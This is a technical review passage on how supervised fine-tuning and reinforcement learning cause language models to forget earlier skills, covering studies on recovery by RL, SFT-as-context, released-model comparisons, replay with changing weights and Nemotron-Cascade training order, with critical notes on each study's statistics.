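Developers often run reinforcement learning after SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this restores abilities that SFT has damaged in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, which here mostly means altered versions of the trained task. They used the card game and navigation task from Chu and colleagues, and a third task in which models trained to find the rank of a matrix had to compute a determinant. The models were Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen 2.5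 7B.

On the altered card game, Llama's accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then fell, while its accuracy on the trained version kept rising. Reinforcement learning brought back much of the loss but did not beat the peak. A set of GRPO runs that started from different points in Qwen's SFT shows how much the starting point matters:

| SFT checkpoint | Altered game before GRPO | After GRPO |
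|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 17.9% | 8.5% |
| 1,500 | 14.1% | 7.7% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a balance of right and wrong answers, and estimate from Llama's results that recovery works when the SFT model solves roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the trained puzzles. But Qwen solved about 61 per cent of them at checkpoints 1,300 and 1,500, and GRPO still roughly halved its accuracy on the altered game. With 234 test puzzles, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so some of the smaller changes could be noise.

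The card game is an odd test of forgetting, because SFT taught the ability that it later damaged. In one run, the model solved none of the altered puzzles at checkpoint 10, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format, and 17.5 per cent at checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues also ran five standard benchmarks, which are further from the training task. These are Llama's scores:

| Test | Peak SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
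|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81% | 62% | 69% |
| ARC-Challenge | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| GPQA | 44% | 32% | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46% | 36% | 37% |
| IFEval | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Two of the four losses disappeared, but scores recovered only 7 of the 19 points lost on CommonsenseQA and 1 of the 10 lost on MMLU-Pro. Qwen lost at most 7 points on any of these tests. All the scores are whole numbers, so each test may have had only 100 questions, which would give most of the scores a sampling error of 4 or 5 points.

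A further experiment is more relevant to ordinary forgetting, because it compares the trained models with the starting model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Jin and colleagues gave it SFT on long reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. Scores are in per cent:

| Test | Starting model | SFT, checkpoint 600 | Then DAPO | SFT, checkpoint 2,400 | Then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
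| IFEval | 54.2 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 39.4 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Safety | 65.9 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 58.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.9 | 49.4 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 47.0 |

At checkpoint 600, reinforcement learning restored between 16 and 46 per cent of each loss. At checkpoint 2,400 it restored nothing, and three of the four scores fell further. "Heals" is too strong a word for these results. The gains at checkpoint 600 are small, but they may reflect suppressed abilities, since mathematics problems don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

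Jin and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen 2.5 7B without any SFT first. After 400 steps, its safety score had fallen from 74.5 to 6.5 per cent and its GPQA score from 33.9 to 15.2, while its mathematics scores had risen slightly. Guessing would earn 25 per cent on GPQA, so answer format probably explains part of that fall. Jin and colleagues think that a model with too little skill at the task gets poor reward signals. These drops are much larger than the small losses that most other studies found under reinforcement learning, but they come from a single run, and the scores don't show whether the safety behaviour was erased or suppressed.

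### Restoring parts of the weight matrices

To find out what SFT had changed, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions and strengths:

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions, called singular vectors, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ gives the strength of each one. Restoring the strengths from the peak checkpoint barely changed accuracy, while restoring the directions changed it much more. In Llama, restoring the directions in the first 10 or last 5 layers recovered accuracy on the altered game, but restoring them in the first 30 layers badly damaged accuracy on the trained version. Qwen's accuracy on the altered game changed less.

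This is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it may seem. The strengths had changed by no more than about 0.005, so a matrix with its old directions and new strengths is almost the old matrix and should be expected to restore the old behaviour. The edit by Palit and colleagues is more informative because it kept all but one component of each update.

### Damage that retraining did not repair

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language part can use. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* trained Qwen2-VL on spatial reasoning with either SFT or GRPO, then took out each model's encoder and retrained it separately. After retraining, the encoder from the SFT model still performed worse than the original pretrained encoder, while the one from the GRPO model did about as well.

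This suggests that SFT can do more damage than changing the answer format or making the model less likely to use an ability it still has. The damage may not have been permanent, because longer retraining or a different procedure might have repaired the encoder.

### Bringing back the starting model

A developer who still has the starting model may not need to repair the trained one. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, have the SFT model answer the question first. The starting model then receives the question and that answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. They tested this on 19 pairs of models trained for mathematics, coding or estimating the nutrients in a meal:

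| Models trained for | Test | Starting model | SFT model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% | 74.8% |
| Nutrition | Noticing that a message isn't about food | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

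The combination keeps most of the new skill and nearly all of the old ones, but it requires running two models for every question. Because the starting model generates the final reply, the result doesn't show that the SFT model kept its old abilities.

Tang and colleagues also gave the nutrition SFT models their own first answers as context, with the same instructions. The old abilities did not return. The models identified non-food messages 17.9 per cent of the time and replied in the user's language 1.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before. This doesn't show that SFT had erased those abilities, because a first answer in the wrong language may make the model more likely to use that language again.

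## Evidence from released models and complete training pipelines

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one narrow task and then tested whether it had lost other skills. Developers who release models usually train on broader data, in several successive stages, and test many skills along the way. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models forget as much. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training and found far less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning had suggested.

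### Counting answers that turn from right to wrong

A model that learns about one US president but forgets another can keep the same average score, so Harmon and colleagues compared answers question by question. Their measure of forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. They count changes from wrong to right separately, as backward transfer.

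Most of their tests are multiple-choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses that may turn wrong the next time. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. If $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are its accuracy before and after training, the corrected figure is

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\;0\right)$$

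The fraction estimates the share of questions that the model first got right by luck. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 per cent, with 100 answers turning wrong and none turning right. The model got 200 questions wrong at first, so about 67 of its right answers were probably luck. The formula expects 30 per cent of those, or 20 answers, to turn wrong by chance, which leaves 80 and a corrected figure of 8 per cent. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6 per cent for a similar example, which doesn't match their formula.)

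The correction is probably too small, because a model tends to guess on the same hard questions both times. A model that knows 73.3 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 80 per cent on both tests. Even if it didn't change at all between them, 5 per cent of its answers would turn from right to wrong. The formula would remove only 1.3 of the 5 points, so the model would seem to have forgotten 3.7 per cent. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count based on answers that agreed across two runs, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Still, a figure of 3 or 4 per cent may mean that a model forgot almost nothing.

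### Results by stage

The table shows some of their results, as percentages of all questions. "Known before" is the estimated share that the starting model answered correctly other than by guessing, which is the upper limit on forgetting.

| Released model | Starting model | Training | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Its pretrained base | Instruction tuning | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
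| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | Its pretrained base | Instruction tuning | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Its pretrained base | Instruction tuning | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B, pretrained base | SFT on reasoning | 72.3 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B, pretrained base | Reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | SFT on a little reasoning data | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
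| OpenThinker2-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | SFT on mixed reasoning data | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | SFT on mixed reasoning data | 62.0 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Nemotron code model, 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | SFT on code reasoning | 72.1 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B, already a reasoning model | Reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting on the scale used by Harmon and colleagues, who call a loss below 10 per cent low and one between 10 and 20 per cent moderate. The models also gained more answers than they lost. The losses look larger as a share of the answers each model already knew, about a fifth for Llama and a tenth for Qwen 2.5 32B.

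These figures compare a pretrained base model with the finished instruction-tuned one, so they measure the combined effect of SFT, DPO and anything else the developer did in between, not the effect of DPO alone.

Harmon and colleagues found the largest losses from instruction tuning in the categories they call Culture and Knowledge. Llama lost 25.3 per cent of the Culture questions and gained 3.9 per cent. But Culture contains only two subtests, on sports and film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about culture in general. The prompts for the base models also included worked examples, while those for the instruction-tuned models did not, which could account for some of the difference.

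Among models that were already instruction-tuned, how much they forgot seemed to depend on the breadth of the training data. The OpenThinker models, which trained on a mix of domains, mostly lost less than the code models, which trained on a narrower set. Models trained on very little data, such as s1.1, also lost little, although nearly all their gains were in mathematics.

Some of the code models' losses came from how they formatted answers, such as putting an answer inside a Python program or giving a number when the question asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to check the replies for correct answers that the usual grading program had missed. This mainly reduced the most extreme results.

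A model can lose little on these tests and still behave differently than before. Most of the tests that Harmon and colleagues used are multiple-choice, and such tests would miss many of the behavioural changes that CapTrack found. Harmon and colleagues also didn't use IFEval. Tang and colleagues did, and the average score of the mathematics models they tested, which included s1.1-32B and OpenThinker2-32B, fell by nearly 19 points after SFT.

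### Whether the training method made a difference

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in the released reasoning models. They suggest the choice of data matters more than the training objective. The finding seems to contradict the direct comparisons, where SFT usually caused much more forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues' sample can't settle whether reinforcement learning makes models forget other skills, because it includes hardly any cases of reinforcement learning on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They list INTELLECT-2 with the models trained from instruction-tuned ones, but it started from QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2's mathematics scores barely improved, and they suspect that the training left the model largely unchanged. Its small loss of old skills is therefore weak evidence that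 reinforcement learning protects them.

Two pairs of models allow a closer comparison because each pair shares a pretrained base model. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had nearly identical results. In the other pair, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B Instruct, whose training included GRPO, lost 21.4 per cent, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 8.7 per cent after SFT. The larger loss may not be due to reinforcement learning, because the Math model often ignored the prompt, sometimes wrote random text in several languages, and was limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, while most of the other models had 32,768.

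The models in each pair also differ in their data, training length and training stages. Huan and colleagues' survey of released models had a similar problem because the starting models differed between the two methods. A difference between two released models could therefore come from any of the choices their developers made.

The size of the weight change doesn't explain the losses either. Harmon and colleagues measured the total change relative to the size of the starting weights. It was about 20 per cent for OpenThinker3-7B and 1.8 per cent for OpenThinker-7B, both trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Yet OpenThinker3-7B lost 8.4 per cent of the answers, while OpenThinker-7B lost 12.6 per cent.

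Weight change did help show when model merging would fail. Merging OpenThinker3-7B with its starting model produced a model that often repeated words or numbers without giving an answer. Merging OpenThinker-7B in the same way slightly improved it. Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging does not yet reliably prevent forgetting.

### Losses in vision-language models

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested released reasoning models that take both images and text. Most did worse than their starting models on visual perception, which text benchmarks can't measure. On LISA, where a model must find the object that a description refers to, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.1, while three released reasoning models of similar size scored 63.1, 47.3 and 42.7.

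Some of the scores probably reflect answer format. One of the three models, Vision-R1-7B, scored zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.6. A model that guessed would get some questions right. The models' developers also used different training recipes, so the losses don't necessarily come from reinforcement learning.

Phan and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves. Alibaba had already instruction-tuned this model, although Phan and colleagues call it the base model. They used GRPO for 500 steps on mathematics and questions about charts and photographs, without a KL penalty. They then repeated the training with other kinds of data mixed in, a remedy known as replay. The table shows four of their nine tests:

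| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Reasoning and replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| Reasoning and replay, changing weights | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

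After training on reasoning alone, the model scored 7.6 points lower on LISA and about one point lower on OCRBench v2, but higher on the other seven tests. This is good evidence that RLVR can damage a particular skill, but it hardly shows a general decline. Phan and colleagues also mention a loss of faithfulness in their abstract but give no score for it.

### Why a KL penalty may not protect other skills

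Phan and colleagues point out that a KL penalty usually covers only the training task. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, the penalty measures only how much the model's answers to mathematics problems have changed. The model could get worse at describing photographs without increasing the penalty. The penalty may still help indirectly, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

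Phan and colleagues didn't test this argument directly. Their only run with a KL penalty also used replay, so it doesn't show what the penalty would do alone. The penalty applied to the replayed tasks too. Compared with the same replay without a penalty, it raised the OCRBench v2 score by 1.5 points but lowered the other eight scores. The penalty evidently added little protection beyond replay.

### Replay with changing weights

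Developers who use replay must decide how much each task should count. Phan and colleagues address this with RECAP (replay-enhanced capability preservation). Their 7B run combined reasoning problems with data for locating objects in pictures and for reading text in them. It used an ordinary SFT loss for the text-reading data and rewards for the other tasks.

RECAP adjusts the weight of each training objective $k$ from its recent losses:

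1. It divides the average loss from 11 to 20 steps ago by the average over the latest 10 steps. This ratio, $c_k$, is above 1 if the loss is falling and close to 1 once it levels off.
2. It measures instability, $i_k$, as the standard deviation of the loss over all 20 steps divided by the sum of the two averages.
3. It adds the two numbers and gives objectives with a higher total more weight.

With $K$ objectives, the weight is

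$$\lambda_k=K\,\frac{e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

The setting $T$ controls how much the weights differ, and the weights always average 1. The aim is to stop training on easy objectives, such as putting the answer between the right tags, once the model has learned them. But the formula gives an easy objective extra weight while it is still improving quickly.

RECAP scored higher than the starting model on all nine tests. It also beat reasoning-only training on every test except VizWiz, which uses blind people's questions about photographs they have taken. But replay itself may explain more of the improvement than the changing weights do, because replay with equal weights had already restored the LISA score.

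The weights also change very little at the chosen setting of $T=5$. If both objectives have levelled off, formatting with no instability and accuracy with an instability of 0.3 (about the value Phan and colleagues observed), accuracy gets only $e^{0.3/5}=1.06$ times the weight of formatting. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to explain the whole gain of nearly 5 points on MathVerse over equal weights. Phan and colleagues give one score per method and no spread across repeated runs, so chance may have contributed.

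LISA is also a favourable test for replay, because the added data included finding objects from descriptions, a skill very close to the one the test measured. It is harder to know whether replay would protect a skill missing from the mixture, which matters for a general-purpose model.

### More reinforcement learning on reasoning models

Reinforcement learning caused much smaller losses in the text-only models that Tang and colleagues tested. They compared the 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek had made by SFT on R1's answers, with 11 released models that other developers had made by training these two further with reinforcement learning.

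The average IFEval score hardly changed, from 42.8 to 42.6 per cent. Changes for individual models ranged from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 6.5. All three 7B models got worse, by 2.0, 2.0 and 3.1 points, while the eight smaller ones improved by 0.6 points on average. The sampling error on each score is about 2 points, so most of the individual changes could be noise, although the declines in all three 7B models may reflect a small real loss.

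The loss is much smaller than the IFEval drops that Tang and colleagues found after SFT. But the R1 distillations began at only 36.8 and 58.8 per cent, well below the instruction-tuned models in that comparison, so their scores had less room to fall. They were also already writing long reasoning, so further reinforcement learning didn't have to change the form of their answers much.

### What developers report about the order of training

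Developers can see how a model changes between training stages, which outsiders usually can't. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-Cascade models with reinforcement learning on one domain after another. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that this procedure resists forgetting because the model learns from its own answers and the reward doesn't force it to copy one exact response. The developers expect problems when two domains have similar prompts but conflicting rewards, for example if one rewards short answers and the other rewards detailed working.

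They therefore kept the overlap between prompts small and moved from general skills to specialised ones. The model trained first on human preferences and instruction-following tasks, then on mathematics, code and software engineering, so that general training would not overwrite the specialised skills. But the later training could still weaken the general skills, as in the run by Yin and colleagues where mathematics training lowered one of two chat scores.

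The next report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), is more cautious. A well-chosen training order caused substantially less forgetting than an arbitrary one, but scores in different categories still fluctuated as the developers added more training environments. Some RLVR stages made the model's answers less varied and its reasoning shorter, which could hurt mathematics. Training on human preferences could weaken instruction following. Both are examples of reinforcement learning harming another skill in a production pipeline, though the developers do not specify how many points were lost to each.

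To address this, they added a stage of on-policy distillation. For each category of benchmark, they picked the saved version of the model that had scored best in validation, then used these versions as teachers for a single student. This can recover a skill that peaked early in training without using another company's model. It also fits the *OPDArena* results, where students lost little if their teacher had been trained with RLVR.

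A repair stage like this can hide forgetting from outsiders who see only the released models. A model might lose some mathematical ability during preference training and regain it through distillation, so comparing the first and last versions would show no loss. Developers also tend to abandon runs that damage important skills, which makes released models a selected sample. Low forgetting in these models shows that developers can often avoid or repair the damage, but it doesn't measure how often a single stage of SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning causes it.
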